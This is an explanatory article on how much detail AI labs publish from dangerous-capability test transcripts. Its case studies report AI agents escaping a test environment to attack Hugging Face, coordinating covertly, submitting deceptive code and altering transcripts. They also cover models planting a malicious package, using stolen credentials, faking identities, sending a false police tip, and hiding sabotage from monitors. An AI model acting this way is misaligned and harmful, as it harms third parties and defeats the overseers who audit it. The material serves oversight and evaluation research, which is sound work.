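# How much transcript detail AI labs should publish about dangerous capability tests

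## What a test transcript contains and how much of it can be published

A dangerous capability test measures whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. AI labs, the companies that build the most capable models, run these tests before releasing a model, and some also give early access to outside evaluators who run their own. Each run produces a transcript, which is a full record of the instructions the model received, the text it wrote and the actions it took. Labs usually publish scores and a summary and keep the transcripts private.

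That practice leaves other researchers with little to check. But a transcript can contain a working method of attack, the name of a company with insecure software, or reasoning that a competitor could copy. A lab can publish a single number, the whole log, or something in between.

### How an agent runs through a test

The simplest tests are sets of questions. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with its GPT-6 Astra model in September, covers a set of 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. The model earns credit for a question only when it picks every true statement and no false one.

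Agents produce much longer records. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. It reads the task, writes some reasoning and makes a tool call, a single action such as running a command. The software around the model carries out the command and returns the result. The agent reads the result and chooses its next action, continuing until it finishes, gives up or reaches a limit.

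Hacking tests are often capture-the-flag tasks. Testers plant a secret piece of text, the flag, in a practice system, and the agent has to break in and retrieve it. A program can easily grade the result by comparing the agent's answer with the planted text, but a match doesn't show how the agent got the flag. ExploitGym, a set of 869 such challenges that OpenAI used on Astra, therefore also has a second AI agent judge whether the first one used the intended software flaw or an unrelated shortcut.

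According to the AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a typical transcript includes the task instruction, the agent's comments as it works, its tool calls and the output of each tool. The institute, a UK government body that tests AI models, ran agents based on nine models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and collected 6,390 transcripts, many of them as long as a novel. It found failures that had little to do with skill but that a pass rate would not distinguish from inability. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off the model provider's detector for policy violations in 30%. Several agents often gave up on hard tasks, and in about 30% of their messages they effectively claimed that the task had no solution.

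Some transcripts also include the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts or answers. Labs often hide this text from users and sometimes from evaluators. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, could read Astra's chain of thought for two days but couldn't read that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

Even a complete chain of thought is an imperfect guide to why a model acted. When OpenAI told Astra not to reason about a trivia question, the model described a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug in its chain of thought and still answered correctly. In another test, a message told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, and some of its successful attacks then consisted of tool calls with no reasoning. OpenAI's monitors, AI models that check a run for misconduct, were much better at detecting sabotage when they could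 read the actions as well as the reasoning. A lab that publishes only passages of reasoning therefore publishes the less reliable part of the record.

Testers often run these tests with the model's safeguards switched off, such as training that makes it refuse harmful requests and filters that block its answers. With safeguards on, a low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that it refused to answer, and a lab needs to know which. On an OpenAI test of 60 questions about the practical know-how behind biological threats, Astra scored 63.33%, well under the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning level. The score rose to 90.00% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. For its most advanced biological tests, OpenAI also used a "helpful-only" version of the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a similar version without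 any safeguards.

Transcripts from a model version without its full safeguards are harder to publish because they may contain answers the safeguards are meant to block. They also record behaviour that ordinary users should not be able to obtain, which is why the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that its results do not reflect performance in public deployment.

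### One run at six levels of detail

In an invented example, a practice server hosts a fictional bakery's website, and the testers have put a flag on a page that only staff can open. They expect the agent to find a weakness in the order page that lets anyone read other customers' orders by changing the order number. One of those orders mentions the staff password.

The agent opens the home page and tries three obvious passwords on the staff login, all of which fail. It lists the files on the server and notices one called "old-notes". In its chain of thought it writes, "Guessing isn't working. This file looks left over from setting up the exercise, but it may help." The file, which a tester forgot to delete, contains the staff password. The agent logs in, sees the flag and reports that it "found a weakness in the site". It has made seven tool calls and never looked at the order page.

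| Level of detail | What the lab releases | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Score | "Solved, 1 of 1" | The agent obtained the flag. |
| Summary | "The agent found a weakness in the site and logged in as staff, in seven steps." | How the lab believes the agent did it, with no means of checking. |
| Excerpts | "Guessing isn't working", and the agent's closing report | The agent changes tactics after a failure. It looks resourceful, partly because the lab left out the next sentence of its reasoning. |
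| Redacted transcript | All seven steps, with marked gaps in place of the reasoning, the password and the name and contents of the file | The agent opened a file and logged in straight afterwards. It never used the order page, so something other than the intended weakness let it in. |
| Full transcript | The same seven steps without gaps | A forgotten file gave the password away, and the agent suspected as much. |
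| Full transcript with prompts and test environment | The above, plus all standing instructions and a working copy of the server | Whether the agent can find the real weakness, because the reader can delete the file and run the test again. |

The lab in this example has been honest. Its score is correct and its summary repeats what the agent reported, but anyone who relied on either would credit the agent with a skill it never used. The redacted transcript is the first level of detail at which an outsider could notice the problem, but only if the lab marks what it removed. If the lab had cut the file-opening step without marking the cut, the login would have looked like a lucky guess.

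Real tests go wrong in similar ways. In one OpenAI test, a model received five candidate proteins and had to work out which would bind to a target, without being told how many would. The transcripts showed that some interim versions of Astra had inferred the number from a label in the test software containing "single_true". OpenAI retired the test, partly because of this leak. Nobody outside the company could have found the leak from the scores.

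### Who may read the material, and when

A lab also has to choose its readers. Under controlled access, it gives sensitive material only to people it has vetted who have agreed to conditions. OpenAI did something close to this with three detailed scenarios of biological or chemical attack, each with a different pathogen and kind of attacker. It withheld the details from the public but shared them with selected third parties, who gave feedback.

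When to publish is a separate choice. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested OpenAI's later model GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it received access on October 26, shared preliminary findings with OpenAI on October 30, and delivered a final report on November 13, four days before the model's public release on November 17. Reporting early and privately was useful. SecureBio had found that one variant, with its outer filters disabled, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening, and OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused them all. Readers outside the two organisations learned of the problem only when SecureBio published its account on December 2, two weeks after the release.

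Delaying publication reduces some risks more than others. A transcript that reveals an unknown browser flaw becomes much less dangerous once the developer has fixed the flaw and users have installed the update. But there is no date after which a transcript that explains how to grow a pathogen becomes safe.

### Reasons to publish and reasons to hold back

The main worry is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named an "information hazard" in a 2011 paper, *Information Hazards*. He defined it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or could spread, and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The more accurately a transcript records a successful attack, the more it may help the next attacker. OpenAI uses the term "information hazard" to explain why it withheld its attack scenarios. How much a transcript helps also depends on what attackers can already find. A log of an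 agent exploiting an old, repaired flaw adds less than one of an agent discovering a new flaw.

The main reason to publish transcripts is to let outside researchers check the lab's work. They can look for faulty tasks, hidden refusals and lucky shortcuts, and judge whether the evidence supports the lab's conclusion.

Publication can also spoil the test. Once tasks or answers are online, later models may learn them in training, a problem known as contamination. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test that asks models to exploit known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and OpenAI thinks earlier exposure to published flaws may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one from 2024 and exploited that instead. The case also supports publishing transcripts, because the record of the run revealed the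 problem.

Readers may misunderstand a transcript, and a lab may fear headlines based on a single alarming passage. Scores can be misread too. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network in all 12 of its attempts, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. In this case, more detail makes the score less misleading.

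Concerns about trade secrets apply most to the chain of thought and to the instructions and software around the model. A competitor could use them to learn how the lab gets its results, or could train its own model on the text, which is called distillation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying it strengthened its protections against unauthorized distillation for that release.

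Publishing transcripts can also harm third parties. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra, found a flaw that let anyone without an account read and change data in a widely used cloud database. Naming the product too early would expose its customers. Logs may also contain personal data or the names of people who had no part in the test. For the lab itself, a published log can become evidence against it in court or before a regulator.

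Redaction addresses some of these concerns much better than others. A lab can remove a customer's name or a few lines of attack code and leave the rest of the transcript intelligible. But when a model without safeguards explains a laboratory procedure, the transcript may consist entirely of the method, so redacting the method would leave nothing to publish. Redaction also does little to prevent contamination if the task and its solution remain visible.

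### What labs publish now

System cards, the reports that labs publish with new models, consist mostly of scores and summaries. The dangerous-capabilities section of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card covers 21 in-house tests: ten on biology and chemistry, six on hacking and five on AI research. It gives a short description of each test and a score or plot, often alongside an earlier model's score, but includes no excerpts from the test transcripts.

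OpenAI reports its most serious findings about Astra only briefly. In one test, its experts asked the model to break into a widely used browser, with up to 64 subordinate agents and almost no human guidance. Astra succeeded after 29 hours against a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and needed another 12 hours for the official release. OpenAI covers this in a short paragraph and withholds the product's name, the configuration and how the attack worked, because some systems may remain unrepaired. That is a reasonable precaution while the risk remains, but it prevents readers from judging for themselves how independently the model worked, which is what the experiment was meant to test.

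The excerpts appear in the chapters on alignment (whether the model behaves as its makers intend) and on monitoring. They include six short samples of reasoning, in which three models answer the same physics question and the same trivia question. They also include a set of snippets that a monitor flagged and one "abridged and redacted" passage from an exercise in which OpenAI instructed Astra to commit sabotage. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as serious misconduct, and the card paraphrases four of them. OpenAI chose all of these examples, so readers cannot tell whether they are typical. A random sample of the 34 would have let readers judge this and added little length. None of these chapters contains the complete transcript of an agent's run.

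Anthropic's card runs to more than 200 pages and covers one model in two configurations. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards, while Mythos 5.1 is for vetted users. About six of those pages discuss the results of four hacking tests. The opening summary condenses months of logs into a few sentences. It reports, for example, that the model worked around safety controls or started helper agents with permission checks disabled in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw during an outside partner's test and read files beyond its isolated environment. Anthropic rates that incident as low in severity and describes it in about a page of the card's body, far less than the log of an agent's run would fill. The appendix prints the questions from Anthropic's interviews with the model about its own welfare, but nothing comparable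 from the weapons or hacking tests.

STREAM is a standard for what reports on chemical and biological tests should contain. Labs have released more of the underlying record after incidents than in their system cards. In 2026, Anthropic published one transcript after its models attacked real systems, and OpenAI allowed outside investigators a limited number of excerpts after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

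## OpenAI and Hugging Face: investigators limited to thirty excerpts of model reasoning

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face. They were attempting ExploitGym, the set of hacking challenges that OpenAI also used on Astra, and many had challenges that could not be solved in the intended way. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents began using an improvised message board to communicate, and about 700 of these joined the attack. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked because they wrongly believed it would check how they had obtained each answer. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.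 OpenAI says the break-in to Hugging Face's systems took place on July 11–13. The company noticed suspicious activity on July 19, linked it to Hugging Face the next day and announced it on July 21. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on August 26. On the same day METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the findings of its investigation with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. OpenAI had invited both groups to investigate and shown them nearly all the relevant transcripts, but it let them publish only thirty verbatim passages of the models' reasoning.

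### What the investigators saw

Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood carried out the investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, including chains of thought, and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files.

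OpenAI first gave METR's team about 80 transcripts of its own choosing and then about 200 more. To find out how much was missing, the team drew a random sample of messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team found the agents behind only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity. It then ran a simple search for every agent that had used the board and handed over nearly 1,200 transcripts. The final set covered a little over 90% of the activity.

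The earlier transcripts left out most of what happened, even though OpenAI had picked them by searching for signs of the intrusion. A reader who had only those transcripts could not have known this. The investigators could measure the gap because they could compare the transcripts with a second record, the message board. A lab that publishes selected transcripts therefore needs to explain how it selected them and, if possible, provide something to check them against.

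The larger set also let the team see which agents had written and read each message, and the team substantially expanded and revised its report. It also learned that agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, so even a full transcript is not certain proof of what an agent did.

Nobody could have read all this material in six days, because most of the transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). The team used GPT-5.6 Sol to search them and pick out passages for people to inspect, although Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. In one case an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-sounding description, and Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked for a second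 review, another copy of the model suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too worrying. *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as saying the AI analysis was often "missing key details".

The investigators knew much of the record only through summaries and excerpts that a model had chosen. If every transcript had been published, other researchers could have taken a random sample or repeated the analysis with a model that had no part in the attack. They would still have had to rely on a model for much of the record, and few of them could spend $400,000 on the analysis.

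### The terms of publication

Before the investigation began, OpenAI limited it to the period from June 26 to July 13 and agreed with METR on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions and whether they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the behaviour.

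The agreement did not cover the strength of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its response or how the behaviour had arisen in training. It also left out related events: agents had used improvised message boards since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after July 13. The investigators could not run experiments on the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. These limits arguably deprived the public of more than any later redaction, because investigators can tell readers that a lab removed a passage but cannot report on transcripts that were never part of the inquiry.

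OpenAI agreed from the start that METR could give a general description of the scope and terms of the work. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. It also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, which led to some changes. Drafts went back and forth for more than three weeks, and OpenAI sent its last redactions on August 24, two days before publication.

The private version of the report, which only OpenAI received, contained more than 100 verbatim passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property. METR kept the thirty it considered most important and paraphrased some of the others.

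The report puts an agent's own words in quotation marks and paraphrases in curly braces. Angle brackets inside a paraphrase mark parts the investigators were not sure they had understood. Square brackets show where they removed or replaced a detail, such as the name of an outside service.

Curly braces in METR's report show readers which passages are paraphrased, but the paraphrases still lose detail. METR directly quotes one agent reacting to the message board with "OH MY GOD!" For several others, it could offer only a paraphrase that begins with the label "[Excitement]". The exact wording matters little in those cases, but it matters more when the question is whether an agent knew that it was doing wrong. One agent came across exposed passwords, considered reporting them and decided that this was not its task. The report paraphrases that thought, so a reader can't tell whether the agent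 weighed the matter or dismissed it in passing.

Besides chains of thought, OpenAI cut figures on transcript lengths and agent budgets, and some background on how it had trained and used the research model. It also cut part of the name of the agent that coordinated much of the cheating. The agent had named itself, but it appears throughout as "PHASEONE[big]" because OpenAI considered the second half of the name to be intellectual property. The agent had an unusually large budget, so the missing half probably gave the size of that budget.

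OpenAI's limit of thirty excerpts applied only to the agents' reasoning, not to the messages they sent one another. METR printed dozens of those messages verbatim, except for small cuts.

### How readers learn that something is missing

The first page of the report includes what METR calls a redaction summary statement, which says that, apart from the places marked in the text, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions."

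The statement is meant for cuts that a lab will not allow an evaluator to describe. When OpenAI removed something, it and METR tried to agree on wording that would tell readers about the removal. If they had failed to agree on an important cut, METR could not have printed the statement in this form. Readers could then have inferred from the change that something important was missing, without learning what it was. This is a little like an auditor qualifying an opinion on a company's accounts without publishing the books.

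In May, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored those models. Each company could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself, and could withdraw partway through without the public learning of it.

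METR openly described what an unqualified statement can leave out. It mentioned a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The companies removed several details that supported its main claims, and METR did not change the statement. It set what it called "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions and dropped some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

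Readers can therefore take an unqualified statement to mean that nothing hidden from them would have changed METR's mind. They still don't know how much is missing, and the statement is little help if they have a different question. For example, a researcher who wants to know how training made the agents so persistent will find only a note that OpenAI removed some context about training.

Still, the terms had improved, although evaluators had gained more freedom to publish their conclusions than the evidence behind them. A year earlier, METR (2025) reviewed experiments OpenAI had run before releasing gpt-oss-120b to test whether someone could retrain the model to make it dangerous. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its post to OpenAI for approval. For the Frontier Risk Report, the companies saw a draft a week before publication, but METR did not need their approval.

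### Trade secrets or help to attackers

OpenAI's own technical report describes the attack in detail, which suggests that the company did not limit the excerpts to avoid helping attackers. The report names the software that the agents exploited, identifies the types of flaw and describes the intrusion step by step. It also gives the number of Hugging Face servers on which agents ran commands (41) and the number of private code repositories they downloaded (four).

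The report included much less of the agents' own words. It quoted a short note from May in which an agent asks others for a missing file. But according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), it left out the more striking messages that OpenAI staff had shown three weeks earlier at Black Hat, a security conference. It also omitted the prompt that OpenAI had given the agents, and it contained no code. Hugging Face's own account, published on July 29, was shorter and more technical, and it included specific lines of code. Someone who wanted to copy the attack would probably learn more from these two accounts than from seventy more passages of reasoning.

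The form of the limit also suggests that OpenAI was protecting trade secrets. OpenAI capped the number of passages but let METR choose them. This would be a strange way to keep hacking methods from the public, because METR could have picked the thirty most instructive passages. Paraphrasing would also do little to hide a method, though it would keep the model's exact words from competitors. The other cuts fit this explanation too, because a rival lab could use an agent's budget and the length of its transcript to estimate how much computing OpenAI devotes to a task, while an attacker would have little use for either.

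OpenAI was already reluctant to release model reasoning before the attack. METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, also omitted some longer extracts. When a reader asked what was missing, METR's Lucas Sato described the omission and said that none of the redactions had affected the conclusions.

OpenAI may also have had an unstated motive, which is that a model's reasoning can be vivid enough to embarrass the company in the press or in court. But the limit did little to prevent that. METR directly quoted a passage in which an agent recognises "a massive real HF security breach", wonders whether it can notify anyone and concludes that there is no user to tell.

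OpenAI also seems concerned about helping attackers. By late August, Hugging Face had shut the agents out and published its own account, so OpenAI's description revealed little new. OpenAI said less about Astra's attack on a web browser, whose flaws might still have been open. A lab worried about helping attackers withholds the method, at least until someone has fixed the flaw, while a lab protecting trade secrets withholds the model's reasoning even when the method is already public.

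### Why labs guard reasoning text

Reasoning text is especially valuable for distillation, the training of one model on another's output. If the training text includes a stronger model's reasoning as well as its answers, a weaker model can also learn how to break a problem into parts, notice a mistake and try something else. A competitor can then copy these habits for far less money than the stronger model's developer may have spent to train them. OpenAI has hidden raw chains of thought from users since it released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

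However, distillation does not fully explain a limit of thirty. To distill a model, a developer would normally want at least hundreds of complete examples, and preferably many thousands. A hundred short passages about a hacking incident would be nearly useless as training data, so allowing all of them would have reduced OpenAI's protection against distillation only slightly more than allowing thirty did.

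OpenAI may have worried more about what a knowledgeable reader could infer. The passages come from an unreleased model, and competitors had no other way to see how it reasoned. The clipped style of the reasoning might hint at how OpenAI had trained the model, and agents often mentioned their budgets and tools. OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid a precedent. If it allowed 100 passages in this report, the next evaluator could ask for the same number, or for whole transcripts. These concerns are reasonable, but they are better reasons for removing particular details than for setting a fixed limit on the number of passages.

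The secrecy matters because the reasoning was the best evidence of what the agents were trying to do. In its account of the intrusion, OpenAI wrote that agents inferred that Hugging Face might host "models, datasets, and solutions" relevant to their tasks, which sounds like a search for the answers. METR's team used the chains of thought and concluded that learning about the scorer was the more important motive. The difference affects what a lab should fix, because locking up the answers would not have stopped agents that already had them and wanted to deceive the examiner. Even so, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), published the next day, described the attack as an attempt to obtain the answers.

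Chains of thought can mislead, as in the example of Astra's sunlit desk, so outsiders have good reason to want more than a few selected passages. OpenAI could have met some of that need without publishing more. It had already let three people read the raw text on its premises, and it could have invited others under similar conditions. It could also release more later, because an old model's reasoning becomes less useful to competitors as their own models improve.

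### The argument over evidence

Cotra (2026), who co-wrote the report, argued a month after it appeared that evaluators should publish far more evidence. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra used the term "evidence transparency" for publishing as much as possible of the evidence behind a conclusion. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but would no longer have to trust their scientific judgement.

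Cotra expected publication to have three benefits. First, AI companies would learn from one another. Sharing detailed safety information privately is socially and legally difficult for them, so they rely on what competitors publish, and system cards rarely contain enough detail for another company to test a method itself. Second, outside scientists, who currently know too little to contribute much, could help set safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but stand to gain less from rapid development than company employees, so they might balance safety and speed differently. Third, the public could judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether the investigation was good, and a company can more easily get away with hiring a friendly evaluator.

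The third benefit is the most relevant to transcripts. For example, METR's account of how it tested the completeness of its data shows why the first 285 transcripts were inadequate and why the final set was much better. If METR had said only that it reviewed "the relevant transcripts", the statement would have been equally true of both sets.

Cotra accepted that evaluators could not be fully transparent, because they have limited time and have to negotiate redactions. The Hugging Face report explains its methods in an appendix but does not include the team's prompts or code. Cotra still thought the report was transparent enough that a careful reader's interpretation would be "about as good as mine".

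A careful reader can follow the report's argument and learn a great deal about its weaknesses, which it describes at length. But most of its figures depend on Sol's classification of the transcripts, and to check one, a reader would need the instructions Sol received and at least a sample of the text it classified. Any prompts METR wrote itself would presumably be easier to release than OpenAI's reasoning text, and other evaluators could use them to test the same method on their own data.

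Other critics objected to OpenAI's control over the investigation. According to Kahn, Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer restricted a crash investigation in this way. Kahn also asked why the team had only six days on site, why it could not examine the earlier escape from the test environment and why it had no access to the main model involved. The other criticisms are valid, but the one about the six days is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had planned for two days and twice invited the team back.

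METR explained some of its restraint in a footnote to the report. Its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and it wants them to keep volunteering information about incidents. METR knew that the report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders to investigate the next one. This concern affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. The concern is reasonable, because OpenAI opened more of its records than labs usually do and was still criticized in detail for what it held back. Critics have much less to work with when a lab invites no outside investigators.

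Labs have continued to work with METR. Anthropic, whose models also attacked real systems that year, has its own agreement with the group. METR also lists an exercise in which one of its employees and one of Redwood's spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its models. METR's restraint may have helped it keep this access, but nobody can know whether a tougher report would have ended it. Readers can't rule out that an evaluator has softened a finding to protect its access.

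Kahn proposes a regulator that could investigate such incidents and compel companies to hand over evidence. That would remove the threat of lost access, but it would not settle how much to publish. For example, US law bars the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, from releasing cockpit voice recordings. The board instead publishes a written transcript of the parts it judges relevant, and the manufacturer cannot veto its choice.

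## Anthropic's release of one transcript after its models attacked real systems

OpenAI let METR quote thirty passages of its models' reasoning. After discovering attacks by its own models, Anthropic promised to publish a whole transcript. It began searching its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI announced the attack on Hugging Face, and found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It summarised them on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

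All three happened during capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, the security company that also tested Astra. Claude had internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, despite being told in the prompts that it had none.

Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with the same name. It attacked that company in four runs, reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data, and continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that programmers use to install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it concluded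 that the target was real.

Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software around the model. It thought the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that they were in a simulation. It also saw it as a hopeful sign that its newest model was the one that had stopped.

Anthropic said it would release a "lightly redacted" transcript of the Mythos 5 run within a week. It withheld the others to protect the affected organisations, and said it would work to publish them once it could. The Mythos 5 run was the natural one to publish first because its intended target was fictional and the model had no information about the security company until the company's scanner installed the package. The log of an Opus 4.7 run, by contrast, would contain the email addresses and chat histories of a real company's users.

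### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

By the end of August, Anthropic had begun to revise its view. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it still blamed poor operational security, but added two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence so that it can keep doing what it is doing, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task.

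In its full report on September 9, Anthropic withdrew the July explanation and wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Anthropic had already quoted a passage in the July report that cast doubt on that explanation. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems it could see gave the year as 2026, which was correct. Anthropic first treated this as a mistaken belief and later as biased reasoning, though the text was the same, so publishing the passage in July had not been enough to settle what it meant.

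The September report also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system. In July, Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for incidents, but the search missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling material for METR, so the investigation had improved Anthropic's account before METR published anything.

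Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Anthropic judged severity itself, and people outside the company may judge differently. On October 9 Anthropic disclosed less serious cases, including one in which Claude sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a homicide. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities to Pressure a GitHub* (2026).

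### Re-running the model from the middle of a transcript

A transcript records what a model did on one occasion. To find out why the model did it, Anthropic used resampling. The company cut the transcript off at a chosen action, changed some of the evidence before the cut, and had the model continue many times. If the model acts differently after the change, that evidence probably influenced its decision. In the longer re-runs, another Claude model simulated the tool responses, so the model under test could not affect a real system.

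Anthropic started one set of re-runs from the point in the transcript just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. When Anthropic added signs that the internet was real, the share of re-runs in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of re-runs, roughly as often as before. In one, it said the registry looked real, or like a very complete simulation, and added "proceeding regardless".

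This is hard to reconcile with the July explanation. If Mythos 5 had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it attack less often. The belief did matter in the extreme case, when Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet. The model then never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

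Mythos 5 could also read the evidence correctly. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the tool replies from the run, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. Anthropic found only three cases in which the model clearly made that judgment during the run.

Momentum may be part of the explanation. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between.

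Resampling also undermined a hopeful sign in the July report, that the research model had backed off after recognising a real company. When Anthropic re-ran the model from the point of recognition, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of re-runs, so the original transcript had captured an unusual outcome. Anthropic cautioned that the model might still have stopped eventually. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. But it might never stop if whatever kept it going the first time also kept it going later.

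Finally, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that models could solve only by going out of bounds, and counted how often each model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or planting a malicious package. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, which are both newer. The rates are probably higher than a fixed exercise would produce, because an AI auditor steers each run and tries to draw out bad behaviour. The newer models also took these actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were fake. The gap between Mythos 5 and the newer models is therefore better evidence than any single rate.

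### What the transcript is enough to check

The September report announced the public release of the Mythos 5 transcript, on GitHub and as a PDF, so that others could build on the analysis. Readers can check some of Anthropic's conclusions against the transcript, which covers a run of 1,881 actions, but checking others requires access to the model or the company's private records.

| Anthropic's conclusion | What an outsider needs to check it |
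|---|---|
| Mythos 5 saw signs of the real internet and carried on. | The transcript |
| It rarely described those signs as real. | The transcript, including the reasoning, and the rules Anthropic used to sort the passages |
| Copies of the model recognised the same signs when they saw them one at a time. | The transcript and access to Mythos 5 |
| Stronger evidence changed what the model wrote more than what it did. | The transcript, Mythos 5 without its hacking safeguards, and a way to simulate tool replies |
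| The model may have had doubts that it did not write down. | The model's internal activity |
| A change in training probably made Mythos 5 worse. | Training records and the version of the model that Anthropic did not release |
| No other incident was as serious. | All 481 million transcripts |

A reader with the transcript could also make simpler but useful checks. For example, Anthropic says that Mythos 5 recognised the evidence as real in three cases, or 1% of all actions. Three out of 1,881 is less than 0.2%, so the percentage presumably refers to a smaller set, perhaps the actions that came with some reasoning. This doesn't threaten the conclusion, but the reader could work out what Anthropic counted. They could also check whether the quoted passages are typical, and whether Mythos 5 really never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

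Someone who reads the transcript in order may be misled as one of Anthropic's monitors was. When Anthropic gave the monitor the full Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's references to a simulation led it to classify them as harmless. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. The reasoning is essential for studying how the model justified its actions, but it's a poor guide to whether they were acceptable. Readers might do better to go through the actions before the reasoning.

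Repeating the resampling is much harder. The filters on Anthropic's generally available Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 block the exercise within the first 7,000 tokens, so an ordinary customer could not simply paste the transcript into one of those models and let it continue. Some of Anthropic's partners have Mythos 5 without these filters and would have a better chance of repeating it.

Redaction can also change the result. When Anthropic replaced the real company's name in the research model's transcript with an invented one, or made other identifying details look fake, the model's rate of backing off fell from 5.5% to zero. A placeholder that protects a victim may therefore remove the clue the experiment is meant to test. Researchers who want to repeat such experiments need controlled access to the original text as well as a public version.

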